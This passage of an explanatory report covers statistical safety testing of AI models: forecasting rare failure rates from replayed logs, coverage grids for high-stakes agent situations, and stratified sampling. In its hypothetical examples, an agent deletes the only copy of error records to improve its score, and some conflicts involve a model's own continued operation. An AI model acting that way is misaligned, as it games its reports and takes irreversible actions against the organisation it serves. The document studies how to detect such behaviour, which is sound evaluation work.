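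The team filed its first version on 6 March 2026 and describes this as before the release of GPT-5.4, but the release seems to have been on 5 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has that date, and the measurement window, which was due to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the team says that nobody looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

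On 20 April, the team replaced the forecasts with new ones from a more realistic replay, keeping the same categories, window and tests. It still made these forecasts without knowing the outcome, but the model had been in use for over six weeks by then.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard prompts look like worse predictors than they were. Someone had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast.

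| Version | Better than the old rates in | p | Better than the hard prompts in | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team published both corrections even though they made its own method look worse. It also warns against treating the final 0.047 as a confirmed result, because it made the correction after seeing the data. The forecasts as they stood in March were not clearly better than either alternative.

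A more realistic replay does not improve every forecast. In its system card, OpenAI estimated that about 47 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would also apply. The revised replay in April gave an estimate of 36.5 per 100,000, but the team then measured 63.4 in real traffic.

### How common must a new kind of failure be?

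A grader checking for the 20 known categories knows what to look for, but an audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has to find patterns that nobody has described. Williams and colleagues assume their audit will find any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and they calculate how common a failure has to be to appear that often in almost every sample.

In 700,000 cases, a failure with a rate of 1 in 70,000 will appear ten times on average. That isn't enough, because the actual count would fall below ten in about 46% of samples. The team allows for up to ten new kinds at once and accepts a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. The expected count then has to be about 20:

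chance of fewer than 10 occurrences when 20 are expected ≈ 0.5%

20 in 700,000 = 1 in 35,000

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. If the assumption about the audit is right, any new kind in that traffic occurred in fewer than 1 in 35,000 conversations. So far, only the hindsight test on calculator hacking supports that assumption. At a rate just below 1 in 35,000, a product with 100 million conversations a day could still have more than 2,800 cases a day.

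The 700,000 conversations also date from after the release. For the forecast, the team had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. By the same calculation, a developer with a sample of that size could count on finding a new kind of failure before launch only if it affected at least 1 in 10,000 answers.

OpenAI's blog post gives a different limit, saying that the company's approach can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate nearly six times lower than 1 in 35,000. Neither the post nor the paper explains the 1 in 200,000 figure or why the two limits differ. They presumably differ partly because a grader written for a known behaviour can count it from very few examples, whereas the audit needs ten.

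Two simple calculations give a limit close to OpenAI's figure of 1 in 200,000. The first takes the rate at which a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one failure on average. At that rate, the tester would see no failures 37% of the time. The second applies the rule of three to 700,000 conversations, which gives 1 in 233,000. A sample of that size would miss a failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations only about 3% of the time. A developer who relies on OpenAI's figure would want to know which calculation OpenAI had in mind.

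Either way, the limit is far above the rates that matter for the worst outcomes. Williams and colleagues mention a once-in-10-million failure, as rare as the database failure in the worked example. That is 50 times rarer than the limit in the blog post.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.5, and later ran the simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Agent tasks come closer to high-stakes situations than chats do, but the sample is much smaller. If a type of failure appeared in none of those tasks, the rule of three would only put its rate below 1 in 18,000. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a note cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

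### The lesson from life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for flight-control software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) argues that no test could show that a program meets such a target. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or about 340 years on a thousand computers working in parallel.

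Butler and Finelli also considered getting around this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using a vote among them to override individual errors. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would again take an impossibly long test. A developer who checks one AI model with another has the same problem, since both models may miss the same thing.

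Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no strong opinion about a program's reliability, and it then runs for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a million clean replays give roughly even odds that the next million conversations will be clean too, and a popular chatbot can handle that many in a few hours. To claim more than this, the observer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could quantify such evidence well enough to show that a program meets the most demanding reliability targets.

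Replays of an AI model are much cheaper than flight hours, and a developer with enough computing power could run 30 million of them. If none failed, that would rule out failures more common than 1 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. Whether that is enough for safety depends on how much people use the product. Suppose a developer wants to show, with the same confidence, that a certain catastrophe will happen at most once a year. The tolerable rate is one divided by the number of conversations in a year, so by the rule of three the developer would have to replay three times that number without a failure. That is three years' worth of traffic, however many users the product has.

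For AI models, that evidence would also be out of date by the time it was collected. Flight-control software may stay the same for years after its tests, but OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, and each was a different model that could fail in different ways.

The ultra-reliability argument applies to testers who treat the system as a black box and draw cases as they occur in use. Testers can also look for dangerous situations directly. In the worked example, a tester needs 30 million uniformly sampled conversations to bound the conditional misbehaviour rate at 1%, but could get the same bound from about 300 suitable prefixes. As a step in this direction, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. A tester who searches directly has to know which situations to look for, and whether the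 300 prefixes represent all the forms those situations take.

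## How can one tell whether a test set covers the high-stakes situations?

A tester who searches directly for dangerous situations needs a way to know when they have searched enough. Software engineers use a coverage criterion, a rule for what a test set must contain to count as complete. A basic criterion requires every line of the program to run in at least one test. This helps little with a language model, because no particular line of code determines whether the model deletes a database.

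*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposes a test coverage criterion for robots based on their surroundings instead of their software. One example is a self-driving car at road junctions. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east and west, there are 15 possible junction shapes, because each of the four roads either exists or doesn't, and at least one must. The car also has to deal with four kinds of road user (cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians). To meet the criterion, the tests must include every kind of road user at every shape of junction, which makes 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

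A test set that fills 45 of the 60 boxes is 75% complete. Alexander and colleagues say it is unclear how much confidence a figure below 100% should give. The list of the 15 empty boxes is more useful, because the testers can write a new test for each.

### Requirements, scenarios and situations

Under requirements coverage, a test set is complete when it has tested every requirement the engineers identified. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) uses the example of a self-driving car overtaking an over-wide vehicle to show what this criterion can miss. If nobody wrote a requirement about over-wide vehicles, such as a lorry carrying a small house, the test set can be complete without including one.

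Scenario coverage is the share of a list of scenarios that the tests include, where each scenario is a fixed sequence of events. One scenario might be that a wide lorry appears and the car pulls out, passes it and returns to its lane. Testing this would catch a car that cannot do the manoeuvre at all. But Hawkins and Alexander argue that much of the interesting behaviour starts once the vehicle has left the expected course, and a fixed sequence doesn't cover that behaviour.

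Situation coverage is the share of possible situations the software could face that the tests include. A situation specifies a starting state and rules for how the surroundings respond, but not the sequence of events. The testers list properties of the surroundings, such as the width of other vehicles, and combine their values. If they list "over-wide" as a value, they can see when no test includes an over-wide vehicle.

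| Criterion | What a complete test set contains | Example for a coding agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | A test of every stated requirement | "Ask before deleting customer data" | Situations that no requirement mentions |
| Scenario coverage | Every scripted sequence on a list | The user asks for disk space, the agent finds an old table, the user approves its deletion | What happens once the agent departs from the script |
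| Situation coverage | Every kind of situation in a defined space | An old table, no backup, full rights and nobody watching | Properties that nobody put into the space |

Testers also have to decide when to tick a box. A constructed scenario might contain a table with no backup, but the agent may finish its task without opening that table. Alexander and colleagues therefore prefer to tick boxes after a run, based on what happened. A replayed prefix largely avoids this problem because it ends where the model has to act. But if the tester records only the model's next action, the test doesn't show how the environment would respond.

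### A grid for AI agents

The features that make a situation high-stakes can be the dimensions of a grid like the one for junctions. The invented example below uses the three features defined earlier, plus oversight and the people affected.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | reversible; hard to reverse; irreversible |
| Access | none; read-only; can change data; administrator |
| Conflict of interest | none; an instruction works against someone's interests; the model's own score or continued operation does |
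| Oversight | a person can stop the action; nobody can |
| Who is affected | the user; the user's organisation; particular outsiders; the public |

Choosing one level from each row gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 combinations, or cells. One cell contains situations where an agent with administrator access takes an irreversible action, its score conflicts with the interests of the user's organisation, and nobody can stop it. For example, an agent that runs a company's servers might have to reduce the number of reported errors before morning, and could do so immediately by deleting the only copy of the error records.

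To check an existing test set, the tester labels each prefix or scenario with its five levels and counts the empty cells. If a case's reversibility is unknown, the tester can't assign it to a cell until somebody finds out whether there was a backup. The most worrying cells combine an irreversible action, administrator access and either kind of conflict. There are 16 of these, one for each combination of the two kinds of conflict, two levels of oversight and four groups of people affected.

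### Covering every pair of values

Writing a test for each of 288 cells is feasible, but a grid of ten attributes with four levels each has over a million cells. Engineers often settle for covering every pair, so that any two levels of different attributes occur together in at least one test. They hope that most faults depend on only one or two conditions.

The grid for agents has 101 such pairs. Each test covers ten of them, because five attributes can be paired in ten ways. At least 16 tests are needed, since four levels of access and four groups of people make 16 pairs, and each test contains only one of those. The following set covers all 101 pairs in 16 tests. Under conflict, "instruction" means that an instruction works against someone's interests, and "own aim" means that the model's score or continued operation does.

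| Test | Access | Affected | Reversibility | Conflict | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | user | reversible | none | a person |
| 2 | none | organisation | reversible | own aim | nobody |
| 3 | none | outsiders | hard to reverse | none | a person |
| 4 | none | public | irreversible | instruction | nobody |
| 5 | read-only | user | reversible | instruction | a person |
| 6 | read-only | organisation | reversible | none | nobody |
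| 7 | read-only | outsiders | irreversible | own aim | a person |
| 8 | read-only | public | hard to reverse | none | nobody |
| 9 | can change data | user | hard to reverse | own aim | nobody |
| 10 | can change data | organisation | irreversible | none | a person |
| 11 | can change data | outsiders | reversible | instruction | nobody |
| 12 | can change data | public | reversible | none | a person |
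| 13 | administrator | user | irreversible | none | nobody |
| 14 | administrator | organisation | hard to reverse | instruction | a person |
| 15 | administrator | outsiders | reversible | none | nobody |
| 16 | administrator | public | reversible | own aim | a person |

This set covers 100% of the pairs but none of the 16 most worrying cells, which combine an irreversible action, administrator access and a conflict of interest. Only test 13 combines an irreversible action with administrator access, and it involves no conflict of interest. Tests 14 and 16 combine administrator access with a conflict of interest, but the damage can be undone. Tests 4 and 7 combine a conflict of interest with an irreversible action, but the model can't change anything itself. A model that misbehaves only when all three conditions hold would therefore pass every test.

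The tester could instead require every combination of three values. Covering all 314 would take at least 48 tests, because access, people affected and either of the three-level attributes combine in 48 ways. Keeping the 16 tests and adding one by hand for each of the 16 worrying cells would take fewer tests, but this works only if the tester already knows which combination to worry about.

*RACC* (2026), a set of coverage criteria for the safety testing of language models, also includes a criterion for pairs. Its attributes are safety-related concepts in a model's internal activations, and it counts how many pairs of concepts the test prompts activate together. It includes combinations because, according to the paper, complex attacks often exploit uncommon ones. The criterion is limited to pairs to keep the number of combinations manageable, so here too, a test set that meets it could still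 miss a dangerous combination of three.

### Where the attributes come from

A grid's usefulness depends on its attributes, and hazard analysis is one way to find them. Engineers start from a harm and work back to the conditions that make it possible. For example, a company permanently loses its customer records only if the agent can delete them, no usable backup exists and nobody stops the deletion in time. These conditions provide levels for access, reversibility and oversight. If the engineers then ask why an agent would delete the records, they may identify the conflict of interest.

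Alexander and colleagues describe tests based on hazard analysis as a strong alternative to situation coverage, because the analysis can reveal a safety requirement that everybody had missed. But engineers mostly do the analysis by hand and on paper, which becomes difficult when several conditions interact. The two methods can also be used together, with hazard analysis supplying the attributes and a program then going through all their combinations.

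Incident reports show which attributes an existing grid lacks. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, for example, the instructions were wrong about the models' internet access. None of the five attributes above records whether the model correctly understands what access it has. Adding that as a sixth attribute with two levels would double the number of cells to 576 and raise the number of pairs to 133, though 16 tests could still cover all the pairs.

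Industry experts often know what goes wrong in their field. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists types of scenario for financial agents, including outdated data, delayed handovers to a human and communication failures between agents. In one example, a payment agent handles routine transfers correctly but has to stop and seek approval when an amount exceeds its authority. The paper also recommends a coverage record that lists which conditions, actions and consequences the testers covered and which they missed.

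Reviewing logs can turn up types of situation that no expert would have listed. A program groups similar prefixes into clusters, and people read a few from each cluster to see what they have in common. But a cluster needs several similar cases, so this method tends to miss the rarest situations, as it did in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

*RACC* gets its attributes from inside the model, so they depend less on human imagination. Alexander and colleagues warn of a problem with a similar approach for robots. If a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, and the engineers test it in all three, they may never notice that it has no plan for snow. Similarly, if a model doesn't represent the difference between a live database and a test copy, a criterion built on the model's internal concepts may not include that difference.

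### A proposal for choosing the scenarios

Even a good grid leaves open which cells matter most. Qi and colleagues propose choosing the set of scenarios with the highest score on the following formula:

score = α × coverage + β × risk + η × combinations − γ × redundancy

Coverage is how much of the range of possible scenarios the set reaches, and risk is how much it emphasises scenarios with severe consequences. The third term rewards scenarios that combine several pressures, and the last penalises scenarios that repeat each other. The Greek letters are constants that weight the terms.

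If the 16 tests in the table were the existing set, a scenario with an irreversible action, administrator access and a conflict of interest would score well as the 17th. It fills an empty cell, could cause severe harm, combines several pressures and resembles no existing test. An 18th scenario from the same cell is harder to judge because it would add to the risk term, but the formula might penalise it as redundant, even though one test is very little evidence of how often the model misbehaves in that cell.

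Qi and colleagues call the formula a design principle rather than a fixed recipe. They don't define how to calculate the four terms or give values for the constants, so two teams could follow it and build very different test sets. To support the broader idea, they checked seven well-known benchmarks against eight aspects of agents' work. In their qualitative judgement, none of the seven covered social context, and only two even partly covered the severity of consequences.

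The main experiments ran 13 models on 100 artificial scenarios in a simulation with five tools, first without and then with two protective measures. One measure marked the output of every tool as untrusted, and the other blocked risky actions that needed confirmation. The severity-adjusted failure rate fell for all 13 models. This is evidence that the measures work in that simulation, but it doesn't show that the formula selects good scenarios. Testing that would require comparing a set chosen by the formula with a random or expert-chosen set of the same size to see which better predicts failures in real use.

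The results illustrate how much a total score depends on the choice of scenarios. The median score was 100% on reliability scenarios and 23% on safety scenarios, so a set with mostly reliability scenarios would have made the same models look far more trustworthy. The larger set has 22 safety scenarios, but the pilot study had only two out of 24, so a single changed result in the pilot would have moved a model's safety score by 50 percentage points.

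### How much is still unseen?

A tester who has sorted a uniform sample of logged runs into types can estimate how much of the traffic belongs to types that have not appeared yet. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing:

share of future runs of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ runs in the sample

Suppose the sample has 1,000 runs, and 40 of them are the only examples of their type. The estimated chance that the next run will be of a new type is then 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. This is because a run picked at random from the sample has a 4% chance of being one of the 40, in which case none of the other 999 runs shares its type. The next run from the same traffic would be compared with 1,000 runs instead of 999, which makes little difference, so its chance of being a new type is also about 4%. With these numbers, random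 variation alone could put the estimate off by one or two percentage points.

The estimate gives the total frequency of the unseen types, but not how many there are. The 4% is probably spread across many types, because any type that makes up more than 3 in 1,000 runs would probably have appeared already, by the rule of three.

It also doesn't estimate how much harm those runs could do. In the invented table of 100,000 conversations near the start, one database situation accounted for 77% of the expected harm. If 4% of those conversations (4,000) belong to unseen types, the database situation could easily be one of those types. The sample would then cover 96% of the traffic but less than a quarter of the expected harm.

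The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the runs into types. If every run counted as its own type, the estimate would be 100%, and if all agent tasks counted as one type, it would be close to zero. The grid's 288 cells are one possible division. The estimate also applies only to the traffic the sample came from.

The formula doesn't work for tests that people or models write, because those tests weren't drawn at random from traffic. Testers can still track how quickly new kinds of failure appear. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) does this for two environments from ASB and AgentHarm, which are existing collections of safety tests for agents. The researchers derived safety rules from the existing tests, used a program to generate 1,000 new cases for each environment, and checked how well the rules covered the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 of the new cases. More cases exposed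 a wider range of unsafe behaviour that the rules missed, though each further batch added less. The paper concludes that complete coverage can't be achieved in practice.

### Does coverage find faults?

A test set could fill every cell and still find no more faults than randomly chosen tests. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from self-driving vehicles. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) reviewed the research up to August 2019 and found 26 relevant papers. Twelve used requirements coverage, eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage. Twenty-three relied entirely on simulations. The papers scored lower on rigorous evaluation, practicality and discussion of their own limitations than on describing their methods, so the review is better evidence of which kinds of coverage researchers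 use than of which kinds work.

Hawkins and Alexander tested situation coverage in a simulation where a car had to find a target on a road map without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's starting point to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 cells. They then put seven faults into the car's software, one at a time. One fault halved the range at which the car could detect road markings, and another made it check for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking.

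In the coverage-guided method, a program generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The comparison method ran every random map it generated, for the same computing time. Hawkins and Alexander repeated both methods five times.

| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 | about 78 |
| Seeded faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
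| Faults revealed by a single map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The coverage-guided method filled more than twice as many cells, but both methods found all seven faults. Its advantage was clearest for the two faults that affected overtaking, where the share of runs that revealed them was 16 percentage points higher. Random maps tended to be smaller, so the car had less need to overtake. In a further set of runs, coverage was only weakly related to the share of runs that found a fault, accounting for about 17% of the variation (r² = 0.17).

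The experiment was not a hard test for the random method. Hawkins and Alexander had chosen these seven faults from a list of 20 because they were easy to trigger. The car's software was also so immature that about a third of the runs had an accident even without an added fault, and the simulation could wrongly count such an accident as caused by the added fault. The three distances were convenient to program but only loosely related to what makes driving difficult. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults are likely to appear only when several conditions occur together.

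Later experiments haven't supported this so far, though they also used simple software. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework* (2021), Tahir and Alexander simulated a car at a T-junction under different weather conditions. When the software had faults, random testing produced more failures than coverage-guided testing. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023), Proma and Alexander suspected that those faults had been too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with subtler faults and expected coverage-guided testing to do better, but random testing again did as well or better. The results were noisy, though. With one of the faults, the coverage-guided runs had fewer failures than with no added fault.

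The T-junction study did find one advantage for coverage-guided testing, which gave more reliable failure rates for individual situations. Without added faults, both methods produced the same total number of failures, but the random method tested some situations much more often than others. In some situations the car failed every time, which means little if the situation was tested only once or twice. The coverage-guided method spread its tests evenly. Reliable rates matter for high-stakes testing because the aim is to learn how often a model misbehaves in a particular kind of situation.

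The car studies are a weak guide to testing with usage logs. Random maps reached over a third of the cells in about 218 attempts, but a uniform sample of conversations may need 100,000 cases to reach a dangerous situation once. Random testing therefore has little chance of finding a fault that appears only in that situation. A more relevant experiment would be to train a model to misbehave only in certain cells of a grid, then compare how many of those cells a coverage-guided test set finds with how many a uniform sample of logs finds.

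### What a full grid can miss

A grid of attributes cannot show a gap for an attribute nobody thought of. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a car-parking robot that might not notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car. They argue that such systems will meet conditions nobody can foresee during development, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

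Alexander and colleagues have only a partial answer. Programmers and testers often make the same wrong assumptions, so a tester who writes tests directly may overlook what the programmer overlooked. Deriving tests from a list of the properties of the surroundings is less direct, which makes repeating the programmer's mistake less likely. Hawkins and Alexander add that the people who make the list will not necessarily make fewer mistakes, only different ones. A uniform sample helps because it doesn't depend on a list and can contain common situations that the grid has no attribute for.

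A weak test can also fill a cell. Every grid relies on the system behaving in much the same way throughout a cell, which it often doesn't. In the example with 60 boxes, a self-driving car might misjudge how long a lorry takes to clear a junction, but only when the two vehicles arrive from certain directions at certain times. The tester could tick the box for lorries at that junction without ever seeing the fault. An AI agent with administrator access and a conflict of interest might likewise behave well when the right choice is obvious but badly when it has a plausible excuse.

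Tests with higher coverage can even be less useful. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians who stepped into the path of a self-driving car. When there were only a few pedestrians, those who moved at random achieved higher situation coverage than those who reacted to the car. The reactive pedestrians created avoidable near-collisions sooner, which ended each test and left less time to collect new situations.

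Alexander and colleagues recommend putting several varied tests in each cell and using more than one criterion. They also think coverage may be most useful for checking tests that people wrote for other reasons, because a program that writes tests only to fill cells tends to produce poor ones. The number of tests per cell also matters, because one test without a failure rules out only conditional misbehaviour rates above 95%.

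Some cells are empty because they are impossible. A chatbot with no access to any tools usually affects the world only through a user who reads its answer and could stop the action. That makes 36 of the 288 cells impossible. Testers can remove them from the grid, since a test set could otherwise never score above 87.5%. In the table of 16 tests, this affects tests 2 and 4, which combine no access with nobody who can step in. If the tester changes both to include someone who can step in, the 16 tests still cover all 100 of the remaining pairs.

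Removing cells takes some care, because the cells that seemed impossible would matter if a company passed a chatbot's answers straight to another program without anyone reading them. Removing cells that are possible but look improbable also takes care, because estimates of such probabilities are always at least slightly wrong, according to Alexander and colleagues. To be confident that a situation is rarer than one in a million, a tester might need an estimate as low as one in 100 million.

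## Can rare situations be sampled more heavily without distorting the estimate?

Testers who can describe a dangerous situation can search the logs for it and replay those cases far more often than they occur in real usage. A raw count of failures would then exaggerate the failure rate, but testers can correct for this if they know how much more often they drew each case. In this method, called stratified sampling, testers divide the logs into groups, or strata, and choose how many cases to draw from each.

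Williams and colleagues suggest extending Deployment Simulation in this way. No AI developer appears to have published such a test on its own traffic yet, although the social media company Pinterest uses a similar method to measure harmful content.

### How it works

1. A cheap classifier, such as a small language model, reads every eligible prefix and flags those that look high-stakes, for example because the agent has administrator access.
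2. The tester decides how many replays to spend on flagged prefixes and how many on the rest.
3. The tester draws prefixes at random within each group, replays them with the new model, and counts the failures.
4. The tester multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of the logs, and adds the results.

With two groups, the estimate is:

estimated overall rate = W₁ × (x₁ ÷ n₁) + W₂ × (x₂ ÷ n₂)

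Here W is a group's share of the logged conversations, n is the number of replays it gets, and x is the number of failures in those replays. Group 1 is the flagged conversations and group 2 is the rest. Put another way, each failure counts as N ÷ n failures (its weight), where N is the number of logged conversations in its group.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that an estimate of this kind is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples. This holds for any division into groups and any fixed allocation, as long as every group gets at least one random draw. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

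Leaving out the weights can cause large errors. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something from outside the current thread. In a random sample, 40 of 1,169 messages (3.4%) did. That was too few to study, so the researchers added a second group enriched with such messages. In the two groups together, the share was 167 of 1,533 (11%). Pooling them without weights would overestimate the rate about threefold, so the researchers estimated it from the random sample alone.

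### A worked example

Suppose a company has logged 10 million conversations and can run 100,000 replays. The classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations, which is 10,000. The new model would misbehave in 1% of the flagged conversations and 0.001% of the others, though the tester doesn't know these rates in advance. That makes about 100 failures in each group, and an overall rate of 2 per 100,000 conversations.

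A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 100 flagged ones. If a group's true failure rate is p, the rate measured from n replays has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For the flagged conversations, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate. In 37% of uniform samples of this size, there would be no flagged failures.

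The tester could instead replay all 10,000 flagged conversations and spend the other 90,000 replays on a random sample of the rest. This lowers the standard error for the flagged rate to 0.1 percentage points. Each flagged conversation has a weight of 1, and each of the other replayed conversations has a weight of 9,990,000 ÷ 90,000 = 111.

Suppose the tester finds 100 failures among the flagged cases and one among the unflagged cases. The estimate is (100 × 1 + 1 × 111) ÷ 10 million, or 2.1 per 100,000. With no unflagged failures it would be 1.0, and with two it would be 3.2. The tester would find no unflagged failures 41% of the time. The estimate therefore still depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one or two of them.

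The formula for the variance shows why:

variance of the overall rate = W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂

The unflagged conversations contribute 99% of this variance. Heavier sampling made the flagged rate ten times more precise, but it reduced the standard error of the overall rate by only a quarter, from 1.41 per 100,000 with the uniform sample to 1.06.

### The best division of the budget

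In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that minimizes the variance. Each group gets replays in proportion to W × S, where S is the standard deviation within the group, or √(p(1 − p)) for a simple count of failures.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best allocation of replays between two groups. The variance is a₁ ÷ n₁ + a₂ ÷ n₂, where a = W²S² and n is the number of replays in a group. Adding one replay to a group reduces its term by about a ÷ n². At the best allocation, moving a replay from one group to the other gains nothing, so a ÷ n² must be the same in both, which makes n proportional to √a, or W × S.

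For the flagged conversations in the example, W × S is 0.001 × 0.0995, or about 0.0001. For the rest, it is 0.999 × 0.00316, or about 0.0032. The flagged group should therefore get about 3% of the budget. That is 30 times its share of the traffic, but 97% of the replays still go to conversations where almost nothing goes wrong.

This treats all failures alike. If a flagged failure does 1,000 times as much harm as any other, and the tester wants to estimate total harm, S for the flagged group becomes 1,000 times larger. The flagged group then gets about 97% of the budget.

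The following table compares the allocations. Harm is per 100,000 conversations, and an ordinary failure counts as one unit.

| Allocation | Flagged replays | Other replays | Error in flagged rate (true rate 1%) | Error in overall rate (true rate 2.0 per 100,000) | Error in harm (true value 1,001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 100 | about 99,900 | 1.0 point | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| All flagged conversations once | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.10 points | 1.06 | 100 |
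| Neyman, all failures alike | 3,053 | 96,947 | 0.18 points | 1.03 | 180 |
| Neyman, weighted by harm | 96,923 | 3,077 | 0.03 points | 5.7 | 32 |

The harm-weighted allocation gives the worst estimate of the overall rate, with an error nearly three times as large as the rate itself. Replaying every flagged conversation once is a reasonable compromise, because it estimates the overall rate nearly as well as the best allocation does and estimates harm ten times better than the uniform sample.

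The last row also requires nearly ten replays of every flagged prefix, since the logs contain only 10,000 of them. Repetition averages out the model's randomness, so the error of 0.03 points holds for the logged conversations. It doesn't reduce the error that comes from applying the estimate to next month's conversations, which will be different.

A harm figure should stay separate from the failure rate. Qi and colleagues note that a score estimates average behaviour if it weights each scenario by its frequency in deployment. If severe scenarios get extra weight, the score becomes a risk-aware assessment instead. Both are useful, but a reader who mistakes one for the other could misjudge how often the model fails.

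### When the best allocation is unknown

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation in each group, which depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating the standard deviations with a pilot run, then allocating the remaining budget. But when failures are rare, the pilot can miss them entirely. A pilot of 1,000 unflagged conversations has a 99% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would allocate none of the remaining budget to that group.

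Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every group's estimated standard deviation. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating the standard deviations would take many labels. They instead sample each group in proportion to its size and favour likely errors within each group. An AI developer could also start from the previous model's failure rates in each group.

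*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives a version of the rule that accounts for cost by dividing each group's number of replays by the square root of its cost per replay. If a flagged replay is a long agent run that costs 100 times as much as a chat, the harm-weighted allocation falls from about 31 flagged replays per unflagged one to about three.

Minimizing variance may also be the wrong goal for a team that checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once it can decide. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that using Neyman's rule can result in rarely labelling the prompts that delay the decision.

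In experiments, the gains over uniform sampling have ranged from modest to large. Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer exam questions ten times each, and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. With 70 graded answers from the model under test, the estimate's squared error was up to 28% lower than with a uniform sample. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found a much larger gain on one set of handwritten digits, where 100 labels gave an estimate about as accurate as 900 random ones did. On other datasets the gain was small, or a simpler method did better.

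None of these experiments involved failures as rare as those in the worked example. The lowest error rate that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro studied was 0.44%, hundreds of times higher than the rate in the unflagged group.

### When the classifier misses something

The 97% figure assumes that every very harmful failure happens in a flagged conversation, but real classifiers miss some. In Anthropic's study of Claude chats, a screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. If the classifier in the example also missed a tenth, about 1,100 high-stakes prefixes would remain in the unflagged group, and the model would fail in about 11 of them.

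The 90,000 unflagged replays would include about ten of these missed prefixes, and there is a 90% chance that none of them would produce a failure. The estimate of harm would then be about 10% too low. In most of the remaining cases, the tester would see one failure and count it as 111. Each failure does 1,000 units of harm, so this would add 111,000 units to the estimate, making it roughly double the true total of about 111,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but a tester makes it only once, and it will usually be a little low and occasionally far too high.

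The best allocation also changes when the classifier misses prefixes it should have flagged. If it misses a tenth of them, the flagged group should get about 9% of the budget instead of 97%, even though a flagged failure is still 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Ten missed prefixes would be enough to make an even split optimal. A tester who puts nearly the whole budget into the flagged group is therefore relying on the classifier to be almost perfect.

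A classifier with no useful signal wastes some of the budget. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which presents a method for checking outsourced model training, simulates cases where suspicious training steps left no trace in the easily computed signals used to sort them. Stratified checking then needed a larger budget than uniform checking. In the worked example, if the flagged group got 10% of the replays, a useless classifier would make the error in the overall rate 1.49 per 100,000 instead of 1.41. If the flagged group got 97%, the error would be 8.1 per 100,000.

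### How to audit the classifier

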